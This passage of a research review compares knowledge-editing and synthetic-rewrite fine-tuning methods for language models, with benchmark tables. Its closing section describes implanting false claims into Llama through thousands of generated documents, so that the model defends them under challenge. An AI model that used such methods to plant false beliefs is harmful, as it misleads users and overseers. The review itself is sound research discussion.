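
The breakdown may describe a different training run. It labels the fine-tuning row "FT-M" rather than FT-UKE. The AdaLoRA row is stronger evidence. Its three scores for AKEW-Loc in Llama average 78.41 in embedding similarity and 37.82 in ROUGE-L. These averages exactly match the locality scores of a variant with adapters on the query and value matrices, not those of the four-matrix version in the main results. If the FT-M row also comes from an earlier configuration, 81.11 could be correct. On this set, FT-UKE therefore either leads AnyEdit* by 0.74 points in embedding similarity or trails it by 0.42, which is too uncertain to support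 a ranking.

### How high locality can mean that little was written

An editor that does nothing has perfect locality. MEMIT comes close to this when it writes many AKEW passages into Llama at once. The table gives embedding similarity, then ROUGE-L, for locality after each batch:

| Method | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 81.98 / 55.73 | 72.28 / 47.34 | 95.39 / 85.04 | 96.39 / 88.05 |
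| UnKE | 77.82 / 43.29 | 73.43 / 34.76 | 76.03 / 36.93 | 77.43 / 40.54 |
| AnyEdit* | 79.24 / 43.33 | 78.16 / 36.37 | 79.45 / 37.17 | 80.01 / 37.77 |
| AdaLoRA | 77.20 / 36.62 | 80.80 / 41.34 | 66.91 / 29.94 | 38.89 / 24.83 |
| FT-UKE | 80.38 / 48.52 | 76.42 / 37.57 | 77.29 / 36.80 | 76.41 / 35.92 |

With 100 passages, MEMIT's locality is 96.39, but its edit success is only 68.27, compared with 64.03 for the unedited model. Its overall score of 68.97 is also barely above the unedited model's 68.08. One possible cause is that different changes under similar keys cancel out, as they can with extracted triples.

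FT-UKE's locality hardly changes between 10 and 100 passages, even though the model reproduces nearly all of the text in both cases. This is better evidence of preservation than MEMIT's higher score. Locality rises slightly for UnKE and AnyEdit* over the same range, but this is weaker evidence because both methods write less of each passage as the batch grows.

The trade-off between locality and accuracy on reworded questions remains even among settings that all write the passage perfectly. With AdaLoRA adapters on the query matrices of every layer, Llama scores 84.51 on locality but only 53.01 on reworded AKEW questions. Adding adapters to the value matrices lowers locality to 78.41 and raises the reworded-question score to 80.35. With adapters on all four attention matrices, the scores are 77.20 and 82.64. The trade-off is smaller when a single layer is fine-tuned directly. Training its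 query and value matrices gives 77.86 on locality and 75.66 on reworded questions, and training the down-projection as well gives 81.00 and 68.88.

Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable. A useful edit has to change the answer to a reworded question but not the answer to a question about a related subject, which is difficult because both can resemble the original question. Locality scores are most informative when comparing methods with similar edit success and paraphrase scores.

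### Whether changed wording is damage

ROUGE-L can penalise a harmless rewording more than a wrong name, as it did with the sentence about Nottingham. FT-UKE's average ROUGE-L locality of 50.04 for Llama on UnKEBench therefore shows that the edits changed the answers, but not whether the answers got worse.

Long answers are especially sensitive to small changes. Even at a temperature near zero, a tiny shift in probabilities can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

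Xiong and colleagues argue that the small changes on downstream tasks support the need for a separate locality test. The changes could also be small because much of the change in free answers is harmless rewording. The factual scores from Deng and colleagues are consistent with this explanation for most methods. Llama-2 scored 72.01 on unrelated factual questions before editing, 70.95 after UnKE, 70.35 after AdaLoRA and 69.98 after LoRA.

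Checking the facts in each answer before and after an edit would distinguish rewording from factual errors. Another control would be to add random noise of the same size as the edit to the same matrix. If the noise changed as much wording as the edit did, we could learn little about the editing method from a locality score of 50. Any change could still be a problem for applications that need stable wording, such as a model that must repeat approved instructions.

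### General ability after many passages

Benchmarks are much more informative when edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* applies 500 passage edits to Qwen2.5-7B, one after another, and tests the model every 100 edits. The unedited model scored 70.4 on MMLU. By edit 100, its score had fallen to 9.5 with AnyEdit and 9.3 with RECT, which keeps only the largest relative changes in an update. Both scores are far below the 25 expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. AnyEdit used AlphaEdit's update here, so the null-space projection did not prevent the collapse.

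ManiEdit kept MMLU at 64.9 after all 500 edits. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 82.8 to 77.4. On the other four tasks, the final score was within about 1 point of the original. MOSE, the strongest rival in edit success, fell from 81.2 to 4.0 on RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another. A method can therefore be competitive in edit success while the model loses the ability to do other tasks. The tests do not include FT-UKE, so they don't show how fine-tuning one matrix would compare.

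Some indirect evidence favours full-parameter fine-tuning. In *EvoEdit*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2025) wrote up to 2,000 invented texts, averaging 142 words, into models one at a time, then asked short questions about them and scored the answers with BLEU. In Llama-3, fine-tuning every weight scored 59.85 in the 100-edit test and 60.42 in the 2,000-edit test. MEMIT's score fell from 36.36 to 15.08 and AlphaEdit's from 39.49 to 19.09, both well below the unedited model's 37.50.

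Scores that low suggest damage, but some of the locate-and-edit methods' disadvantage came from their input, which was automatically extracted triples instead of the texts. The scores also measure performance on new passages, so steady scores do not rule out losses elsewhere. Still, the steady scores are evidence against the assumption that training every weight on a stream of passages must quickly ruin a model.

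### Adding preservation to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not have to leave other behaviour unprotected. A standard approach adds a second term to the passage loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's on ordinary text $x$. The KL term penalises only changes that affect these predictions, whereas UnKE's term penalises any change in a hidden state, even one that has no effect after the upper layers. However, computing the KL term requires a pass through the whole network for each sampled text.

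*KLOD* (2026) proposes a training objective that separates learning the target from preserving the probabilities of everything else. It cites work by Gangadhar and Stratos, who made standard fine-tuning competitive by training on the answer given its question and adding examples to keep unrelated behaviour unchanged. *FisherEdit* argues for protecting the individual weights that matter most to general behaviour, instead of blocking changes along whole directions or shrinking every change equally.

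Cao and colleagues protect old knowledge by merging weights after each edit. Their method, also called EvoEdit, adds noise to the text's embeddings during training, then selects the weight matrices most important to the new passage. For each one, it computes

$$\theta^t \leftarrow \beta\,\theta^0 + \gamma\,\theta^{t-1} + \eta\,\theta^t, \qquad \beta + \gamma + \eta = 1$$

where $\theta^0$ holds the original weights, $\theta^{t-1}$ the weights before the latest edit and $\theta^t$ the newly trained weights. In Llama-3, this raised the BLEU score in the 2,000-edit test from 60.42 to 64.85. In GPT-2, it lowered the score from 56.33 to 47.53.

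The merge limits how far the weights drift, but it also weakens earlier edits. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each merge removes 10% of a matrix's accumulated change from the original. After 20 further edits that select the same matrix, only 12% of an early edit's change would remain, unless later training restored it.

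## Can the edited model answer questions about the facts in the passage?

A model can recite a passage and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which UnKE has written a text about a composer, Kathy Saltzman, into Llama-3-8B. When asked the question used for the edit, the model reproduces the text, including the fact that the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra have performed her work. But when asked which renowned groups have performed her work, it answers only that she is a talented musician. After the same edit, Qwen2.5-7B names two different orchestras, the Los Angeles Philharmonic and the Boston Pops.

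### One passage with three facts

Zhou and colleagues give a similar example about the biologist Kalevi Kull. The passage says he was born in Florentia on May 16, 1952, to Mart and Liisa Kull. They trained Llama-3-8B on the passage in three ways, including their own method, COIN, and then asked it about each fact.

| Question | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was he born? | Correct, and adds the date | Correct, with extra text | Correct, and adds the date |
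| When was he born? | Wrong: repeats a phrase about his birth certificate | Wrong: same phrase | Correct |
| Who were his parents? | Correct | Correct, with extra text | Correct |

The fine-tuned model starts its answer about the date with "According to his birth certificate", the words that directly follow the date in the passage. It may be continuing the passage from there instead of stating the date.

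ROUGE-L penalizes extra or reordered words especially heavily in answers this short. The fine-tuned model's "Florentia on May 16, 1952" scores 0.33 against the expected "Florentia", and COIN's "On 16 May 1952" scores 0.57 because the expected answer puts the month first.

Judging by UnKE's average scores, a model edited with it would probably reproduce this passage when asked the question used for the edit, but fail most of the three questions in the table. A harder test would require the model to combine facts from different passages. If a second edit placed Florentia in Chile, the model should be able to answer "Chile" when asked which country Kull was born in.

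### High recitation scores, low fact scores

UnKEBench comes with short sub-questions of this kind, and Deng and colleagues call the accuracy on them FactScore. They borrowed the name from an earlier metric that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each one against a source. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Method | ROUGE-L, original question | FactScore |
|---|---|---|
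| UnKE | 98.73 | 42.49 |
| LoRA | 85.09 | 34.49 |
| AdaLoRA | 92.17 | 27.67 |
| MEMIT | 40.96 | 26.39 |
| ROME | 45.05 | 24.44 |
| FT-L | 7.26 | 15.69 |
| Unedited model, passage in the prompt | 39.37 | 94.60 |

UnKE has the highest FactScore of the editing methods, at 42.49, but the model still gets more than half of the sub-questions wrong. Models that recite the passage better don't reliably answer questions about it better. AdaLoRA scores 7 points higher than LoRA on ROUGE-L but 7 points lower on FactScore. Deng and colleagues do not report how well the unedited model answers the sub-questions without the passage, so it is unclear how much of UnKE's score comes from the edit.

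UnKE beat both adapter methods, which in turn beat ROME and MEMIT. The comparison between locate-and-edit methods and gradient fine-tuning is incomplete, because FT-UKE did not exist yet and FT-L uses the restricted loss.

The last row of the table, where the unedited model has the passage in its prompt, reverses the usual ranking. The model gets nearly all the facts right, but its ROUGE-L score is low because it answers the original question in its own words. Deng and colleagues reply that this is reading comprehension, which language models are trained for, and that it is "akin to 'cheating'" because the model's internal knowledge does not change.

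Putting the passage in the prompt is indeed not an edit. The tester supplies the correct passage with every question, whereas a real system would have to find it first and process it each time. But the result is still useful as a ceiling, because it shows that the passages contain the answers, that Llama-2 can extract them from the text, and that the scoring method counts them as correct. The 52-point gap between 94.60 with the passage in the prompt and 42.49 after editing therefore reflects a weakness of the edit. Someone choosing between editing a model and pasting in the text would also want to know which gives more correct answers.

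A user could combine the two approaches by asking the edited model the original question, leaving the recited passage in the conversation, and then asking about a single fact. This might bring UnKE close to the ceiling, but the user would have to know the original question, and the recited passage would take up as much of the prompt as a pasted copy.

### Facts that depend on the text before them

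One explanation, from Zhou and colleagues, is that a model trained directly on the passage learns each fact with all the earlier sentences in its context, but a user's question comes without them. They call the model's dependence on those sentences "context reliance".

They trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on AKEW passages and sorted the questions by where the answer appears in the text. Scores were lower for facts after the sixth than for the first fact, by up to 38.3% in embedding similarity and 56.0% in ROUGE-L. They then put the text that originally preceded each fact in front of its question, after checking that this text did not contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely, which suggests that the model had stored the later facts but could not retrieve them from the question alone.

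Some of this pattern may have other causes. An unedited model might also guess better with the earlier sentences in its prompt. The passages tend to open with basic facts and end with vaguer praise, such as a musician's "dedication to his craft", and questions about that praise are harder to answer in the expected words. However, the decline persisted when Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training steps from 10 to 30, so too little training is an unlikely cause. The decline was steeper in larger models when they tested Qwen2.5 at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

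Zhou and colleagues support the explanation with a theorem about a simplified one-layer model after a single gradient step. The model attends to a relevant token, such as a name, and to a context token that happens to be nearby. Let $a$ be the attention on the context token divided by the attention on the relevant one, $r$ the strength of the old answer's link to the relevant token, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After the step, the two answers have these scores:

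| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context token present | $\eta$ | $r/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ |
| Context token absent | $\eta/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ | $r$ |

With $a = 1$, $r = 0.71$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the new answer scores higher than the old one when the context is present (0.80 to 0.50) but lower when it is absent (0.57 to 0.71). The update split the new link between the two tokens, so the name alone is too weak a cue to produce the new answer.

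Zhou and colleagues call context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but the theorem establishes it only when $\eta$ lies between $1/(1+a^2)$ and 1. With $\eta = 1.2$ in the same example, the new answer would also win without the context, by 0.85 to 0.71. The theorem shows how context reliance can arise, but the evidence that it is common comes from the experiments.

Simple remedies did not work. Training on each sentence separately helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, possibly because a sentence on its own may not show who "he" refers to. Training on reworded versions of the text lowered scores for facts at every position in the passage.

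### What COIN changes

COIN (COntext-INdependent editing) is a form of localized fine-tuning with two extra terms in the loss:

$$\begin{aligned} L ={} & L_{\text{passage}} + \frac{\alpha}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)\\ & + \beta\,\lVert (W - W_0)K_0K_0^T\rVert^2 \end{aligned}$$

The first extra term penalises the difference between the model's next-token predictions given all the preceding text and its predictions given only the last $k$ tokens. $k$ is 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for pretrained ones. This should let the model produce a fact without being given the sentences that come before it in the passage.

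Such a short window will often leave out the subject's name. For example, the five tokens before Kull's date of birth cover little more than "born in Florentia on", so COIN may teach the model to give this date for anyone born in Florentia. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window may miss the most useful words.

The second extra term limits changes to the outputs for ordinary text. It uses the same kind of key statistics from Wikipedia as MEMIT, but protects common directions more heavily. If the statistics give two directions weights of 100 and 1, MEMIT penalises changes to them in the ratio 100 to 1, and COIN in the ratio 10,000 to 1.

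These are the results on the UnKEBench sub-questions for the instruction-tuned models, with ROUGE-L $F_1$ first and recall second:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.49 / 22.91 | 13.44 / 23.98 |
| AnyEdit | 13.59 / 19.68 | 14.13 / 24.91 |
| UnKE | 17.05 / 24.04 | 14.13 / 25.30 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 31.57 / 39.66 | 24.48 / 39.86 |
| LoRA | 23.66 / 41.55 | 29.95 / 59.08 |
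| AdaLoRA | 25.47 / 46.97 | 29.47 / 59.43 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 36.00 / 57.30 | 30.98 / 71.81 |
| COIN | 44.48 / 64.60 | 35.25 / 75.67 |

Fine-tuning one layer does much better than UnKE and AnyEdit, which score close to the unedited model. The fine-tuned model's recall of 71.81 in Qwen suggests that its answers contain most of the expected words along with a lot of other text. AlphaEdit scored lower than fine-tuning one layer on the whole passage, even though Zhou and colleagues gave it an unusual advantage by converting the test questions themselves into the triples it edited.

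Zhou and colleagues do not list FT-UKE as a baseline, but their one-layer fine-tuning is close to it, with the same loss, learning rate and limit on steps. The main difference is that they trained on the text alone, without a question or the chat template. Of all these comparisons, theirs is the strongest evidence that localized fine-tuning gives more usable knowledge than UnKE or AnyEdit.

Zhou and colleagues report a 25.6% improvement for COIN, which is a relative gain in ROUGE-L precision on UnKEBench in Llama, from 31.54 to 39.62. The corresponding gain in $F_1$ is 23.6%. Most of the gain in precision seems to come from the preservation term. Adding only that term to fine-tuning raises precision to 36.88, while adding only the context term raises it to 33.68. On AKEW questions written as incomplete sentences, however, the context term alone raises $F_1$ from 51.75 to 58.63, while the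 preservation term leaves it almost unchanged.

COIN reduces the problem it targets. With COIN, ROUGE-L falls by 22.9% from the first facts to the last, compared with 41.8% for plain fine-tuning. But its advantage is much smaller in the pretrained version of Llama, where plain fine-tuning has an $F_1$ of 54.55 on UnKEBench and COIN has 56.63. Plain fine-tuning scores only 36.00 in the instruction-tuned version, so part of its weakness there may come from training a chat model on raw text.

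### Writing in each fact before the passage

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a locate-and-edit method, FABLE. They argue that UnKE learns to map one question to one long text without storing the separate facts, so FABLE writes in the facts first and then the passage.

GPT-4o writes questions and short answers about each sentence of the passage, then adds rewordings of each question. For every question, FABLE searches for a change δ to the hidden state of the question's last token that makes the model give the short answer. It then trains layers 4, 5 and 6 to produce these changes, spreading them across the layers much as MEMIT does. Next, it trains layer 7 to reproduce the whole passage, as UnKE would, with an extra loss term that keeps this layer's outputs for the fact questions the same.

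Wang and colleagues also built a test set called UnFine from UnKEBench and two parts of AKEW. Its main measure for facts is the hit rate, the share of key phrases from the expected answer that appear word for word in the model's answer. For example, FABLE's answer in Qwen names the New York and Los Angeles Philharmonics as the groups that have performed Saltzman's work. This answer would get half credit, for one match, if the two expected phrases are the names of the orchestras in the passage. The hit rate does not penalise extra text, so a model that recited the whole passage for every question would score 100.

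These are the results for Llama-3-8B on the UnKEBench part:

| Method | ROUGE-L for the passage | Hit rate on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.69 | 5.00 |
| FT-L | 13.35 | 7.60 |
| MEMIT | 49.64 | 12.51 |
| UnKE | 93.39 | 20.55 |
| AnyEdit | 90.34 | 23.69 |
| FABLE | 97.78 | 53.31 |
| FABLE, facts only | 9.13 | 55.04 |
| UnKE with the same question–answer pairs | 92.12 | 54.11 |
| AnyEdit with the same question–answer pairs | 17.71 | 41.31 |

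FABLE more than doubles the hit rate of UnKE and AnyEdit, but UnKE does equally well when it trains on the same questions and answers. Wang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the improvement on factual questions comes mainly from the extra data, though they attribute it mainly to their method. FABLE's two-stage design helps mainly with recitation, where it scores about 6 points higher than UnKE trained on the same data.

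The training and test questions may also overlap. The introduction to *FABLE* describes the training pairs as coming from UnFine, while an appendix describes a separate procedure for producing them. Even if the wording differs, both sets are about the same short passages, so FABLE is trained on much of what the test covers. Its hit rate in Qwen2.5-7B is still only 31.35, compared with 17.63 for AnyEdit.

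UnKE improves on the unedited model here, but it did not in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The prompts could explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues set aside five UnKEBench items as worked examples for the prompt. UnKE's edit depends on the hidden state at the end of the question, and text before the question changes that state.

FABLE's only fine-tuning baseline is FT-L with EasyEdit's default settings, so its comparison cannot show whether locate-and-edit methods or gradient fine-tuning is better. The missing experiment is to train FT-UKE on the passage together with the same questions and answers.

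### Combining facts from separate passages

A model may answer every question about single facts and still be unable to combine them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE, a set of short edits with questions that require two to four facts. Fine-tuning scored 71.66%, compared with 34.01% for UnKE and 29.22% for the unedited model. But this score only measures how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. When the fine-tuned model's output had to match the new answer exactly, the score fell to 5.63%.

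Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, tested whether an edited model can combine facts from different passages in free-form answers. They expanded each MQuAKE fact into its own paragraph and edited two to four paragraphs into the model at once. In one example, one paragraph gives Louis XV's religion as Christian Science and another names Ibn Saud as the founder of Christian Science. The test question is who founded the religion that Louis XV practised. They also used UnKEBench to test the model on single facts in a passage.

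In both tests, the editing prompt is only "Introduce Louis XV" or something similar, so it doesn't indicate which facts the questions will cover. This makes the tests harder than the usual one for UnKE and AnyEdit, because both methods tie their edits closely to the editing prompt.

The table gives percent accuracy on UnKEBench facts, single MQuAKE facts, and questions that combine those MQuAKE facts, in that order. HPSE is the method Liu and colleagues propose.

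| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 15.3 / 1.1 / 6.0 | 16.6 / 1.0 / 8.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.6 / 6.3 / 9.3 | 27.3 / 4.2 / 6.0 |
| AnyEdit | 30.6 / 7.7 / 10.0 | 28.8 / 6.0 / 8.0 |
| UnKE | 25.3 / 2.5 / 6.0 | 29.5 / 3.0 / 8.0 |
| COIN, reimplemented | 53.4 / 43.9 / 10.7 | 35.5 / 21.1 / 6.7 |
| FT-M | 23.1 / 14.2 / 5.3 | 20.5 / 9.4 / 5.3 |
| FT-M with HPSE | 30.9 / 29.6 / 8.7 | 30.0 / 17.8 / 6.7 |
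| LoRA | 46.6 / 73.3 / 32.0 | 56.1 / 68.3 / 41.3 |
| LoRA with HPSE | 58.5 / 83.2 / 54.7 | 61.4 / 82.8 / 50.0 |

Scores below about 10% on the combined questions probably do not show an ability to combine facts. After MEMIT, Qwen2.5 gets only 1.1% of the single facts right but is marked correct on 6.0% of the combined questions. Liu and colleagues ask each combined question in three wordings and count it as correct if any of the three answers contains the expected name, so a model can be marked correct by chance.

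LoRA scores far higher than the locate-and-edit methods on every kind of question, and it is the only plain editing method in the table that can combine facts to a useful degree. LoRA trains adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer, whereas FT-M trains a single down-projection. This may be why LoRA does better than FT-M, but nobody has tested the two with matched settings.

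FT-M's results depend heavily on the model. In both Qwen models, it does worse than AnyEdit on UnKEBench facts and better on single MQuAKE facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, it beats all four locate-and-edit methods on both kinds of facts and answers 28.7% of the combined questions, while those methods answer at most 8.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, AnyEdit scores 28.1 on UnKEBench facts and FT-M scores 19.1.

FT-UKE is again not listed by name, but this version of FT-M is nearly the same method because it uses the chat template and trains one down-projection. Liu and colleagues edited layer 8 in the Qwen and Gemma models and layer 16 in Llama. FT-UKE's own settings could give different results, especially since FT-M does best in Llama, the only model where it trains a middle layer.

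High scores on UnKEBench facts can hide a different problem. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each answer states the expected fact, so reciting the whole passage counts as correct. In one case, they asked Llama which artists the songwriter Elvin Penner had written hits for. The models edited with LoRA, COIN and AnyEdit all recited his biography, which does mention Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. To detect this, Liu and colleagues measured how different a model's answers to different questions are, on a scale from 0 to 100. COIN scored 73.4 on facts in Llama but only 17.4 on this measure. (They had no official code for COIN, so their version may not match the original.)

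### Using the prompted model as a teacher

HPSE (Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing) uses the same ability that Deng and colleagues dismissed as cheating. Its teacher is the original model with the passage in its prompt, and its student is the model being edited, whose prompt contains only the request to introduce the subject. The student generates an answer, and training moves its prediction for each next token towards the teacher's.

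A student that hasn't learned the facts quickly goes off topic, and the teacher can't correct facts that never come up. HPSE therefore has the teacher write the next token when the teacher gives its most likely token a probability above 0.3 and the student gives that token less than about a seventh of the teacher's probability. For example, if the teacher gives "Taylor" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.01, the teacher writes "Taylor". If the student gave it 0.2, the student would continue by itself.

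Liu and colleagues show that without the teacher's help, a student sampling its own text produces the first $j$ tokens of an unknown fact with a probability of at most $e^{-2j}$ at their settings. For three tokens, this limit is about 0.25%. With Qwen2.5, the teacher wrote 26.8% of the tokens in the first round of training but only 1.7% by the third. The loss also includes the ordinary fine-tuning term for the passage itself.

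This term accounts for much of the improvement. In Qwen2.5 with LoRA, accuracy on combined questions was 32.0% with ordinary training and 33.3% with the teacher's corrections alone. Using both raised it to 51.3%, and having the teacher generate tokens raised it to 54.7%. In the Louis XV example, the model trained with plain LoRA gets the religion right but names a made-up Parisian mystic as its founder, while the model trained with HPSE correctly names Ibn Saud.

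Training on text also keeps its advantage when edits accumulate. After 100 UnKEBench passages were written into Qwen2.5 one after another, the model answered 25.9% of the questions about single facts when trained with FT-M and 16.1% with LoRA. Combining each method with HPSE raised these figures to 30.7% and 28.3%. The model answered 7.4% when edited with AnyEdit and 0.4% with UnKE.

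## Fine-tuning on many rewrites of a text

Almost all the methods so far work from the passage as written. Gradient training can instead use hundreds or thousands of new documents that a language model writes from the text. The aim is for the trained model to know what the text contains, but it doesn't have to recite the original wording. Researchers therefore test it with questions and tasks instead of comparing its output with the passage.

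### From one text to a training corpus

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called EntiGraph in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. It builds the corpus in two steps:

1. A strong model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the source document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The same model gets the document again, together with two or three of these entities, and writes a new text about how they relate. It does this for every pair and for many of the triples.

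The model meant to learn the material then trains on the new texts with the ordinary next-token loss, as in pretraining, with some general web text mixed in to limit forgetting.

The Strachey passage might yield four entities (Strachey, Nottingham, the Liberal Party and the office of Queen's Counsel), which make six pairs and four triples. A text about Nottingham and the Liberal Party would probably start with the constituency and mention Strachey later, whereas the passage starts with Strachey. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

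### Why variety should help

Training on varied rewrites helps partly because they state the same fact in both directions. Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a problem known as the reversal curse.

Variety should also reduce context reliance, the dependence on preceding sentences that Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose each training step adds one unit to the link between the new fact and each thing the model attends to. After ten steps of training on the same passage, Strachey's name and the words around it have 10 units each, so the name supplies half of the total. After one step on each of ten documents with different surrounding words, the name still has 10 units but each set of surrounding words has only one, so the name supplies 10 of the 11 units in any document.

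Zhou and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a passage lowered scores, which seems to contradict this. But a paraphrase usually keeps the facts in their original order, so each fact still follows the same information. Paraphrases were also the weakest kind of rewrite in larger experiments.

Yang and colleagues give a third reason, using a mathematical model in which training memorises exactly the relations that the text states. If the source says how A relates to B and how B relates to C, the trained model knows these two relations but not the one from A to C. EntiGraph picks a pair of entities at random and, if a chain of stated relations connects them, writes out the direct relation. Three entities have six ordered pairs. The source covers two of them, and only A to C can be deduced. After $t$ random picks, the expected share of known relations is

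$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6}\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^t\right)$$

This rises from 33% to 47% after ten picks and cannot exceed 50%, because rewriting adds no information that the source doesn't imply. With many entities, the curve becomes a mixture of such exponentials. It rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the number of picks, and finally levels off. A curve of this form closely fits the accuracy Yang and colleagues measured, though a mixture of exponentials could fit many smooth rising curves.

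### Training every weight on 455 million tokens

The source texts were 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They average about 5,000 tokens each and come to 1.3 million in total. EntiGraph turned them into 455 million tokens, or 350 for each source token. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B on this corpus for two epochs, drawing about one batch in ten from general web text. They then asked 4,609 multiple-choice questions that named the article and its author:

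| Model | Text available when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39.49% |
| Llama-3-8B trained on EntiGraph's texts | None | 56.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | Retrieved excerpts | 60.35% |
| Llama-3-8B trained on EntiGraph's texts | Retrieved excerpts | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 | The full article | 86.09% |

Training on the rewrites gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. When the model also had the retrieved excerpts, training added only about 2 points.

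Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned this baseline and settled on four epochs. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow set of texts harmed the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, improved answers to factual questions by training on a raw passage. But they trained on about 100 tokens at a time and asked for facts stated in them, while many QuALITY questions require understanding a whole story.

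The experiment also shows that full-parameter fine-tuning can store a large body of text in a model's weights without ruining the model. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the rate Xiong and colleagues used to train all layers on single passages. This supports the suspicion that the high rate caused those failures.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from GPT-4's abilities. Yang and colleagues point out that the trained model scored higher than GPT-4 did without the articles, so it can't simply have absorbed what GPT-4 had already learned about them in training. However, GPT-4 had access to the articles while writing, and it is much better than Llama at interpreting them. It may have included inferences in its texts that Llama could then memorise. Yang and colleagues checked some of the generated texts for a few books and found no factual errors.

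The main experiments test question answering and summaries of the articles rather than unrelated behaviour, so they don't show how well the general web text prevented forgetting. After further training on instructions, the model won 6.25% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, close to the 7.7% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The model could therefore still follow instructions, but this result doesn't measure how much of its earlier ability it lost.

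### More rewrites, simpler prompts

Later work suggests that the amount and variety of text matter more than an elaborate pipeline. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, difficult questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. It runs each prompt many times and trains the model on the combined output. With the same number of training tokens, SPA equalled or beat EntiGraph and several other methods on three sets of questions about source texts.

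One of these experiments used texts about as long as the passages in UnKEBench. Tang and colleagues took 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and generated up to 3,200 rewrites of each. The rewrites came to 120 million tokens, or 4,000 for each source token, which implies that the passages averaged about 150 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B generated the rewrites and was also the model trained on them, so the rewrites did not rely on a stronger model's understanding of the passages.

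An earlier method, SEAL, used five rewrites per passage. Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.2% in that setting and 70.74% with 27 rewrites. SEAL trains the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for texts that help a model trained on them answer questions. This makes better use of a small number of tokens, but at larger scales the generated texts become too similar and the gains shrink.

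*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) also found that paraphrases and generated question–answer pairs eventually stop helping. In Active Reading, the generator first proposes ways to study each document, such as analogies or links to other knowledge, and then applies them. With this method, accuracy kept rising up to 4 billion generated words, but recall of specific facts still fell as the number of source documents grew. The remedies tested included raising the learning rate and mixing in general pretraining data.

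*KItCAT* (2026) changes the training objective by corrupting the input text. Its gains add to those from paraphrases and EntiGraph data.

### False facts under challenge

The most direct comparison with a locate-and-edit method concerns false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether an edited model merely repeats a claim or also uses and defends it, which they call belief depth. Each of their 24 claims came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and others ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

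They compared three ways of getting a claim into Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Locate-and-edit:** They split the description into single-sentence facts and edited these in with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic-document fine-tuning:** A model planned types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then individual documents, and then wrote and revised 40,000 of them. The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

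The documents averaged about 500 tokens and totaled 20 million tokens per claim. If a description has around 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 20,000 generated tokens per source token, far more than EntiGraph uses.

The tests of generality checked indirectly whether the model used the claim. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether the answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Prompting and synthetic documents both made the model use the claim in such tasks, except for some of the least plausible claims, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

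When challenged, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained model was still inconsistent about the least plausible claims. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

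Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering. Letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens barely changed how often its answers agreed with six of the false claims.

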